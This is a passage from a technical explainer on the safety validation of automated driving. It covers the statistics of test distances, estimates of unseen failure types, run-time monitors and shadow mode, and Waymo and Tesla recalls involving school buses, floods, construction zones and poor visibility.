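where M is the distance that all vehicles cover in a year and N is the number of rear-end collisions. Suppose M is 700 billion km and N is 200,000. Some of these collisions happened after a driver had a good reason to brake, so the developer multiplies N by a factor below 1 to remove them. With a factor of 0.7, 140,000 collisions remain, or one per 5 million km. A safety factor of 2 makes the criterion stricter, so the accepted rate A is one unnecessary braking per 10 million km.

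This comparison is cautious because most unnecessary braking does not end in a collision. However, it is generous about the benefit of emergency braking, which can't prevent every rear-end collision. A system that caused as many collisions as human drivers do could therefore cause more than it prevents. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO defines risk and acceptance criteria in terms of harm but also applies them to hazardous behaviour, as this example does.

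The next step assumes that unnecessary brakings follow a *Poisson distribution*, meaning that they occur one at a time, independently and at a constant average rate. A system with rate A then has a probability of e^(−Ad) of covering a distance d without an event. If the developer wants a system at or above the accepted rate to pass with a probability of at most α, the distance has to satisfy

e^(−Ad) ≤ α, or d ≥ −ln(α) / A.

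For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0, so the car must drive 30 million km without an event. If the plan allows one event, the condition becomes (1 + Ad) · e^(−Ad) ≤ 0.05, and the required distance rises to 47 million km.

| Confidence | Distance with no event | Distance with one event |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 11 million km | 23 million km |
| 95% | 30 million km | 47 million km |
| 99% | 46 million km | 66 million km |

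ISO's example uses a confidence of 67%, and the standard sets no minimum. A confidence of 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% probability of being acceptable. Many good systems would fail too. A system with half the accepted rate has a 22% chance of completing 30 million km without an event, and one with a tenth of the accepted rate has a 74% chance.

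The developer has to choose the number of permitted events before the test. Suppose the plan is to drive 30 million km without an event, but one occurs and the developer extends the test to 47 million km. A system whose event rate is exactly at the limit can then pass with no events in 30 million km or one event in 47 million km, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The formula also does not show whether the test drives were representative. If the system brakes unnecessarily only at signs on bends in low sun, 30 million km on straight motorways will not reveal the fault. Betschinske and colleagues note that developers have to argue separately that their routes cover the relevant scenarios.

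### Distances for rarer accidents

Fatal crashes are much rarer than rear-end collisions. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) assumes one critical mishap per 100 million miles and recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. The factor of three comes from the zero-event formula, where −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need about 14 years to cover 300 million miles.

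Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes even more miles, because distinguishing two similar rates takes many events. At Koopman's assumed rate, showing a 20% reduction with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take roughly 14 billion miles. In *Driving to safety*, the best-known calculation of this kind, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. They therefore argued that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release.

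A large manufacturer can drive the 30 million km calculated for emergency braking, but not the distance that the same calculation gives for a car without an attentive driver. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, nevertheless suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems. If so, most of the evidence for a Level 3 system has to come from sources other than road testing.

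### Ways to shorten the road test

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance. For each, they asked whether developers can calculate the reduction, whether the approach threatens the validity of the result, what is still needed before anyone can use it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals.

| Approach | Source of the saving | Main difficulty |
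|---|---|---|
| Split the acceptance criterion | Not all hazardous behaviour causes harm | The probabilities may depend on the system |
| Split the hazardous behaviour | A precursor is more common and easier to count | Old data may not fit the new system |
| Use redundancy | Developers test each channel separately | Channels may share a weakness |
| Lower the required certainty | Less confidence takes less driving | It is hard to justify |
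| Test sequentially | An event does not force a restart | A test without events rarely gets shorter |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Earlier vehicles provide some evidence | No agreed method sets how much |
| Choose high-yield routes | Hazardous events are more frequent there | No one has worked out the correction |
| Analyse extreme values | Near misses help to predict collisions | The result depends on the measure of closeness |
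| Replay recordings | New software runs on old drives | New sensors would have recorded different data |
| Test selected scenarios | Uneventful driving drops out | There is no agreed threshold for coverage |

The paper finds that none of these approaches is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none can completely replace road testing. It acknowledges that its ratings are a matter of judgement, but the difficulties in the table are real.

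Splitting a hazardous behaviour into steps and estimating the rate of each may not reduce the test driving needed. An emergency braking system first predicts a collision and then decides whether to intervene. Suppose it makes one false prediction per 10,000 km, and one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking. It then brakes unnecessarily once per 10 million km. The developer can measure the rate of false predictions in a few hundred thousand kilometres. But showing with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 leads to braking takes about 3,000 false predictions without any braking. Collecting them takes 30 million km, as far as testing the rate of unnecessary braking directly. The method reduces driving only if the false predictions come from another source, such as recordings from an earlier vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues note that developers would then have to show that the old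 recordings produce the same kinds of false prediction.

Extreme value analysis is more promising. Developers measure how close the system came to the hazardous behaviour on ordinary drives, fit a distribution to the closest cases and extrapolate to estimate how often the behaviour itself would occur. In studies reviewed by Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and colleagues used much less driving than the zero-event test requires to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. However, the extrapolation relies on near misses and collisions following the same pattern. A car that usually keeps a safe distance but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian may produce few near misses before a collision.

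### Importance sampling

Simulated tests can make rare events common and correct for this afterwards, a technique called *importance sampling*. Let P(x) be the probability of a scenario x in traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. After n tests, the estimated probability of a crash is

(1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/q is the weight of the test.

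Suppose a very close cut-in occurs in one of 10,000 encounters, but the developer simulates 1,000 encounters and includes a very close cut-in in half of them. Each of these 500 runs has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of them end in a crash and none of the other 500 runs do, the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash per 50,000 encounters. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need 50,000 runs on average to see one crash.

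The ordinary runs have a weight of about 2. A single crash among them from an unsuspected cause would raise the estimate a hundredfold. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a developer who happens to see no such crash may get an estimate that is far too low. The method is therefore efficient for dangers the test designer can anticipate, and much less so for others.

Real traffic consists of many decisions by many drivers, which makes it hard to choose a good q. Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by training the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that training focused on the critical ones. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

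A team at the University of Michigan has since developed the approach into a test for independent assessors, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At every moment, the program looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, based on how often human drivers make each manoeuvre and how dangerous it would be. It then makes dangerous manoeuvres by that vehicle more frequent and leaves the others to drive normally. The weight of a lap is the product of the ratios P/q for all these decisions.

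In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. In a separate test of 14 basic skills, such as reacting when another vehicle cuts in, the system passed six.

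During the laps, the testers also found failures they had not anticipated. When another vehicle encroached slightly on a small roundabout, the car planned a new path and then stopped permanently. This happened only at certain relative positions, and the developers fixed it after receiving the report. In another case, the car stopped in a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because the software predicted other vehicles' paths without considering traffic lights. The developers already knew about this limitation, which was listed in the Autoware manual, but the testers did not.

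Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of all objects instead of camera and lidar data, so their crash rate excludes the effects of every triggering condition of perception, such as glare or unusual clothing. They also report that simulated human drivers crashed at nearly the same rate as real drivers, 2.93 compared with 3.00 times per million miles. However, they had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics, which weakens this confirmation. Either problem could change the conclusion about a system with a crash rate close to that of human drivers, but not about one 1,000 times worse.

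### Failures seen only once

Importance sampling estimates the total rate of failure, but developers may also want to know how much of the risk comes from conditions they have not yet encountered. The *Good–Turing estimate* approximates this from the number of failure types they have seen exactly once. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

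Suppose test cars have recorded 400 failures over 2 million km, and 12 of them are the only examples of their type. If an engineer removes one failure at random, the chance that its type is missing from the other 399 is 12/400, or 3%. The next failure on the road will be compared with 400 earlier failures instead of 399, so the probability that it will be of a new type is also about 3%. The cars have 200 failures per million km, so about 6 of those should be of new types.

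This is also an estimate of the failure rate that would remain if the developer repaired every known type perfectly. The rate would fall from 200 to 6 per million km, but if every failure were an unnecessary braking, it would still be 60 times the accepted rate in the earlier example.

The estimate rests on only 12 failures, each the sole example of its type, so the true rate could easily be 50% lower or 50% higher. If no type had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which is hardly credible. The result also depends on how engineers group the failures. If four of the 12 share a cause, such as water on the lens, they become one type with four examples, and the estimate falls from 6 to 4 per million km.

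A type of condition with two examples may be almost as poorly understood as one with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to the total probability of all types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. A developer could use this to judge where a learned component has too little data to be reliable.

To decide whether to release a system, developers need an upper limit on the remaining risk as well as an estimate. They also tend to check the results repeatedly and stop testing when they like them, which invalidates ordinary confidence limits. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method based on betting.

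A hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets that fewer than 1% of test sessions will reveal a new type of failure. In the boldest version of the bet, each session without a new type multiplies the money by 1.01, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true probability stayed at 1% or more, the money would not grow on average, and the chance of its ever reaching 20 dollars would be at most one in 20. A gambler who reaches 20 dollars therefore has 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%. This takes about 300 sessions in a row without a new type. The zero-event formula gives the same number, but the bet also lets the developer check after every session and stop at any time. Li and colleagues average over more cautious bets and later starting points, because otherwise the many discoveries at the beginning would ruin the gambler.

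In a test on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 types, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the next one had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new type. Using an AI judge with occasional checks reduced the reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896 but increased the sessions needed to 8,943. The method also works when the tests contain a different mix of tasks from actual use, provided that developers know the ratio between the two and can weight the results, but they seldom know this ratio for road traffic.

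### The heavy tail

The number of kinds of unsafe surprise matters as much as their total rate. Koopman compares two cars that each have one unsafe surprise per million miles. One car has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000, all equally likely. Each car drives 1 billion test miles and encounters about 1,000 surprises, and the developers repair every kind they see.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
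|---|---|---|
| Distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | practically all | about 1% |
| Surprises of a kind seen only once | practically none | about 99% |
| Distance between surprises after all repairs | very long | 1.01 million miles |

The car with 100,000 kinds of surprise is hardly safer after 1,000 successful repairs. Its surprises have a *heavy tail*, meaning that most of them come from many kinds that are each extremely rare. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by driving the car and fixing each failure that occurs.

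Koopman's slides put a question mark after the claim that the real world has such a heavy-tailed distribution. The Good–Turing estimate offers a way to check. If nearly all recorded failures are the only examples of their kind, the tail is heavy, and driving more and repairing each failure individually will help little. If most kinds occur repeatedly, continued testing should help. Ordinary software provides some evidence for heavy tails. In the IBM systems, for example, most faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. The coding agents' 538 failure types also came from at most 1,033 failed sessions, though the count of 538 comes from an automatic grouping of the failure descriptions.

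The best reply to the argument is that one repair can remove many kinds of surprise. A developer who sees a mattress on the road will train the network on many objects that fall off vehicles. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form 2,000 groups of 50, and a repair for one kind also works for the rest of its group. Over 1 billion miles, the car would encounter about 39% of the groups, and repairs would increase the distance between surprises to 1.65 million miles, which is much better than 1.01 million but still far from a solution. The post itself recommends using observed data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. Developers would have to test how far a repair to a neural network extends, and retraining can also create surprises.

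### Bayesian stopping rules

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that a system is acceptable, which the zero-event formula does not. The developer must first choose a *prior*, a distribution that expresses which failure rates seem plausible before the test, and then update it with the test results. ISO's formula comes from a Bayesian paper by Littlewood and Wright, *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software* (1997). With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the required distance without an event is the same 30 million km.

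The *Jeffreys prior*, which statisticians often consider neutral, puts more weight on rates near zero and reduces the distance by 11 million km, to 19 million km. The car and the test drives are the same, so the reduction comes entirely from the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that Bayesian statistics alone does not justify a shorter test, and recommend the flat prior until there is an agreed method for including earlier knowledge.

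Littlewood and Wright examined what to do when a program fails during a test. A common rule is to repair the fault and start the same test again, treating the repaired program as new. This seems strict because the developer gets no credit for the successful operation before the failure, but it also ignores the failure, which is evidence that the program may be worse than expected and that the repair may not have worked.

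With a flat prior and no credit for the repair, a test with one failure takes 47 million km in total. If the failure occurs after 5 million km, the car has to cover another 42 million km, while restarting the test would require only 30 million. If it occurs after 25 million km, another 22 million are enough. Restarting is too lenient when the failure comes within about the first 17 million km, so a conservative rule should require more evidence after an early failure.

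### Evidence from redundant sensors

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian methods to avoid the "approval trap", in which a developer builds a car and then needs an enormous test fleet to show that it is safe. The framework supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Developers identify hazardous scenarios, design redundant sensors for them, measure how often each part fails and combine the results in a simulation. They then examine which uncertainties affect the risk most.

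Testing sensors individually can reduce the number of encounters needed to estimate a car's risk. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. With a flat prior, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, so that the car fails to brake, is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, roughly 100 times as many.

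The hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that a pedestrian in dark, wet clothing appears in heavy spray in an average of two of every 1,000 encounters, and that each sensor then has a 50% chance of missing the person. This would add only one miss per 1,000 encounters to each sensor's record, so the data would look much the same. But at least two sensors would fail in half of these cases, or once per 1,000 encounters. The system's failure rate would be about 90 times the estimate, and almost none of the reduction would be real. There is also a 13% chance that the condition would not occur at all in the 1,000 encounters.

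Werling and colleagues include an analysis of dependent performance in their framework and call the independence in the example a first assumption. They also criticise ISO 21448 because it suggests that developers divide a vehicle-level criterion among components but does not explain how. Their framework supplies much of the missing method for known influences. The most serious threat to the framework remains an unknown condition that affects several sensors, and only testing the sensors together can reveal such a condition.

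### Evidence after retraining

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. If a developer retrains a neural network, the distance driven with the old version does not count towards the test of the new one. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 40 km/h needs about ten months to cover the 30 million km in the emergency-braking example, so a developer who retrains every three months would never finish the test for any version. The method of Li and colleagues has the same limitation. It assumes that the probability of a new failure type only falls as testing continues, but retraining can increase it.

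One option is to store the sensor data from earlier drives and run the new software on it. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice in the industry, and accept that it can replace a new road test provided that only the software has changed and the developer has validated the replay. Replay works well for detecting unnecessary emergency braking, because engineers can see whether the new version would have braked on an empty road. It works less well for a system that steers continuously, because once the new version chooses a different path, the recording no longer shows what its sensors would have detected or how other drivers would have reacted. A different camera, or even a new mounting position, can also make the old data unsuitable.

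Replay can be misleading if the developer has trained on the same recordings. Suppose the developer retrains the network from the earlier example, which failed 400 times over 2 million km, until it completes those recordings without a failure. The zero-event formula would then put the rate below 1.5 per million km with 95% confidence. But the Good–Turing estimate for the unseen types is 6 per million km, and the replay provides no evidence about them because none occurred in the recordings. A valid test needs drives that had no influence on the retraining.

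After retraining a network, developers can also keep the evidence that does not depend on it. The rate of hazardous behaviour from a given triggering condition is the frequency of the condition multiplied by the probability that the system then behaves hazardously. Retraining changes the probability but usually not the frequency, such as how often pedestrians step out from between parked cars. When the frequency is unchanged, developers need to retest only the system's response. If an upper bound on each factor holds with 97.5% confidence, the product of the bounds holds with at least 95% confidence. In a design like that of Werling and colleagues, developers who retrain the camera network can also keep the separate records of the lidar and the radar, but they have to check again whether the sensors fail together. This reuse is possible only for conditions and components that somebody has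 identified, so it helps least with unknown scenarios.

A third option is to give the old version's results partial credit through the prior. If the old version covered 30 million km without an event and the developer counts half of this, the new version needs another 15 million. But nobody has a reliable way to justify a particular fraction. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably, as with the detector described earlier, which gained 60 new failures while losing 110 old ones. The credit should therefore depend on a comparison of both versions on unused recordings. Substantial credit seems reasonable if their decisions differ only in a few harmless cases, but many unexplained differences would justify none.

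The objection therefore applies to the headline distance but not to all the evidence. Recordings, exposure data and tests of unchanged components can remain useful after retraining. The estimate for unknown scenarios is the hardest to carry over, because it depends on how the new network reacts to conditions that neither the old version nor its developers have encountered. A developer who frequently retrains the network needs a steady supply of new driving data, and has to keep some of it away from the people and programs that train the network.

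## Detecting and resolving unknown conditions after release

Vehicles in service soon cover more distance than a test fleet. If 3,000 driverless taxis each drive 300 km a day, they cover 30 million km in 33 days, which is the test distance calculated for emergency braking. Vehicles in service will therefore encounter triggering conditions that the test drives did not include. The manufacturer has to notice these conditions, judge how serious they are and change the system, preferably before anyone is hurt.

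### The operation phase in the standards

Clause 13 of the 2022 ISO standard covers the time after customers start using a function. It sets out topics for manufacturers to observe in the field and a process for evaluating and resolving issues.

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 does the same for AI systems. The August 2024 draft divides the work into collecting field data, evaluating the risk, choosing countermeasures and, where necessary, retraining, revalidating, re-approving and redeploying the AI. The clause also covers periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, the documented case that the system is safe enough, so a manufacturer has to review it even if nothing has gone wrong.

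A single event is hard to judge because it gives little information about how often such events occur. One event in 10 million km is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between one in 400 million km and one in 1.8 million km. Engineers can narrow this range by searching stored recordings for similar cases.

How an incident is judged also depends on what the system is compared with. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The impact energy at that speed would have been more than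 five times as high.

This is a good argument about the braking, but it takes the speed of 17 mph as given. An analysis like that of Nolte and colleagues might conclude that the hazardous behaviour was passing double-parked cars near a school too fast, and so began before the child appeared. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how the taxis are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to speed limits.

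### Restrictions, repairs and staged deployment

A manufacturer can restrict a function within hours, for example by keeping cars off certain roads, but new software usually takes weeks. Since retraining or reprogramming can create new triggering conditions, manufacturers often install an update on a few vehicles first.

Suppose an update causes one hazardous event per 100,000 km. If the manufacturer first installs it on 150 of 3,000 taxis, those taxis cover 315,000 km in a week and have about a 96% chance of at least one event. The expected number is three, compared with 63 if all the taxis had received the update. However, the other 2,850 taxis keep the old problem for another week. Staged deployment is also unlikely to reveal much rarer problems. At one event per 10 million km, the 150 taxis would have only a 3% chance of an event in that week.

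### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle must respond to some unknown conditions before engineers have identified them. A *run-time monitor* is software in the vehicle that estimates whether a learned component's output can be trusted. It may measure the component's uncertainty, for instance by running several networks and comparing their outputs, or check whether the input resembles the training data.

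The monitor in SMIRK, the experimental pedestrian brake, is of the second kind. It compares each picture with a reconstruction by an *autoencoder*, a network that reconstructs unfamiliar pictures badly. A common score for such a monitor is the mean squared difference

S(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, x̂ᵢ its reconstructed brightness and n the number of pixels. The monitor rejects the input if S(x) exceeds a threshold.

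A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones. Suppose a monitor makes one decision per minute and one minute in 10,000 contains a condition the network cannot handle. The detection and false-alarm rates in the table are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions detected | 95% | 60% |
| Ordinary minutes rejected | 5% | 0.1% |
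| False alarms | 3 per hour | 1 per 17 hours |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 0.2% | 6% |

Even with the high threshold, 94% of the alarms are false because the condition is rare. A taxi that stopped at every alarm from the low threshold would be useless and would probably endanger the cars behind it.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can also be much higher for one group of people than the average. SMIRK's monitor wrongly rejected about 1.8% of all pedestrians within 80 metres, but about 3.7% for the construction worker. It detected every geometric shape, but this was an easy test because simple shapes look very different from people.

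### Familiar inputs that cause errors

A monitor of this kind measures how unusual an input is, not whether the network's answer is correct. A network can fail on pictures that closely resemble its training data. For example, detectors miss many cars hidden behind other cars, even though such cars are common in recordings.

A dangerous detail can also be too small to push the score over the threshold. Suppose a picture has a million pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, ordinary pictures score about 0.0100 and the threshold is 0.0120. A distant object covers 20 by 20 pixels, and the autoencoder replaces it with road, which causes an error of 0.5 in each of these pixels. This adds 400 × 0.5² / 1,000,000, or 0.0001, so the picture scores 0.0101 and passes. Calculating a separate score for each small region would make the object easier to notice but would also give the monitor many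 more chances to raise a false alarm.

The leaf patterns that make a network miss a stop sign are even harder to detect, because every part of the image is ordinary. A monitor for the camera network also does not check the planner, which may receive a correct list of objects and still decide wrongly which vehicle should go first.

### Fallback to a minimal risk condition

When a system detects that it has left its operational design domain, or that an insufficiency has made its behaviour potentially hazardous, it needs what ISO calls a *fallback* to take over. At Levels 1 and 2, the fallback is the driver, who should already be watching. At Level 3 it is a user who must be ready to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 it is the system itself. The fallback either continues driving or brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, which ISO defines as a state that reduces the risk when the vehicle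 can't complete its trip. This is usually a stop, at the side of the road if possible.

A vehicle can easily check the conditions of its operational design domain that it can look up or measure directly, such as the type of road or its own speed. Weather is harder to check, because a forecast covers a whole district, while water can collect in a single underpass.

Trying to stop can also take a vehicle into the hazard. During a storm in Atlanta in May 2026, a Waymo taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, according to the passenger's account in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). A condition that stops dozens of taxis at once is more serious than one that stops a single taxi, because together they can block streets that emergency services need. CBS News' *California DMV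 blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) mentions taxis that shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

### Running a new model silently

A manufacturer can run a new version in the background of cars in service before it controls any car, a practice often called *shadow mode*. The new version receives the same sensor data as the old one and computes what it would do, but only the old version steers and brakes. When their outputs differ, the car stores a few seconds of data and uploads them for review.

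Suppose reviewers examine 400 disagreements and find that the new version was right in 300 and the old one in 100. The new version would have made 200 fewer errors over the same distance. The 100 cases in which only the new version was wrong are the most useful, because they may reveal triggering conditions created by the update. But if both versions made the same mistake in 500 other cases, the comparison would miss them all. It measures only the difference between the versions, so the total risk could still be high.

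Shadow mode, like the replay of old recordings, works only until the two versions would move the car differently.

### Four cases from the road

Three recalls by Waymo and an investigation of Tesla show how these processes work in practice. The official documents do not classify the causes according to ISO 21448, so the entries for condition, insufficiency and foreseeability are interpretations.

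| Case | Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | A stopped bus with its signals on | The software gave priority to getting out of the way | Yes, every US state has a law on it |
| Waymo, floods | Deep water on a faster road | The car slowed for the water but did not stop | Yes, and a taxi had been stranded earlier that month |
| Waymo, freeway works | Ramps and lanes closed by signs or cones | The software missed the closure or gave priority to other hazards | Yes, some closures were planned in advance |
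| Tesla, poor visibility | Glare, fog or dust | The cameras lost vehicles ahead, and the monitor warned late or never | Yes, Tesla had built the monitor for it |

None of these conditions would have surprised an experienced safety analyst, but the companies seem not to have known how their own systems would respond to them.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its taxis sometimes stopped for such buses and then drove on. Waymo had designed the software to keep its taxis out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes treated the taxi as obstructing the bus or another priority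 vehicle, and moved it.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved a repair on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first case. By then the taxis had received 12 citations related to the behaviour. Waymo's safety board did not decide on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles until 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. No collisions had occurred.

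The feature for priority vehicles already existed, so an update seems to have made previously harmless scenarios hazardous. Under a strict reading, the problem could also count as an ordinary design mistake, and therefore as a systematic fault under ISO 26262.

Shadow mode would have suited this problem well because the two versions would have clearly disagreed: the old one would have stayed behind the bus, and the new one would have driven on. If this happened in one of 1,000 encounters, a shadow-mode trial would need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of recording it at least once. According to Blad, Waymo's safety chief told a television station in January 2026 that the taxis encountered school buses thousands of times every week, so a trial on the whole fleet could have reached that number quickly.

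The violations continued after the repair. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations by 1 December. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine incidents going back to May 2025. The August release may therefore not explain all of them either.

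A case from January shows that the same behaviour can have another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes an automated taxi in Austin that correctly stopped for a bus and then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

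Asking a human is a reasonable fallback when the system is uncertain, but here it contributed to the incident because the design let one wrong answer override a safe stop. ISO includes remote assistance in the scope of ISO 21448 where it can lead to hazards, so a developer would have to analyse the remote assistant's possible errors as well as the sensors'. A second confirmation before driving past a possible school bus would delay the vehicle by a few seconds.

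On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Waymo's reply is encouraging, but citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and reported.

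### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The water washed it into a creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports. Another empty taxi had become stranded in the same city earlier that month.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at a lower speed. It had no rule to stop in that situation, so a better monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not have helped. The recall covered software dating back to March 2022, so the insufficiency may have existed for four years before a flood of this kind exposed it.

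Waymo restricted its operations on the same day, using weather information and map changes to keep taxis away from faster roads that might flood. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. When it reported to NHTSA in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

The restriction failed within weeks, during the Atlanta storm. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding began before the weather service had issued a flash-flood advisory, one of the inputs Waymo used. The passenger whose taxi got stuck in the church car park said that it later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then got stuck again under a bridge after choosing the lane with more water. The incidents in the car park and on the flooded road also raise doubts about whether the car always recognised the water, so the insufficiency in Atlanta may have differed from the one in San Antonio.

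A restriction based on forecasts can't cover a burst water main. The newspaper asked Waymo how a taxi would respond to one and got no answer. Floodwater caused problems for Waymo again in November 2026, when several of its cars stalled in San Francisco traffic, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Stopping may have been the safer response there, even if it frustrated the drivers behind them.

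### Freeway construction zones

The third recall is the clearest example of a repair that did not last. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April 2026 in which Waymo taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when uncertain. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

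The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the freeway suspension is the remedy for now. On the same day, Waymo issued a second recall for the same fleet because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

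The reports describe 13 events within about five weeks in spring and 11 within about six weeks in autumn. The software update may still have reduced the risk, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. To tell whether it did, one would need the number of closed lanes that the taxis encountered in each period, which Waymo has but has not made public.

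### Tesla in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, so a human driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021 the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and added a monitor to detect when glare or dust degraded the images. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. It closed the first stage in March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 2.4 million vehicles with the system.

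In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. Two insufficiencies acted together, as in ISO's example of the driver-monitoring camera. The cameras lost track of the vehicle ahead, and the monitor that should have alerted the driver failed to do so in time under the same conditions.

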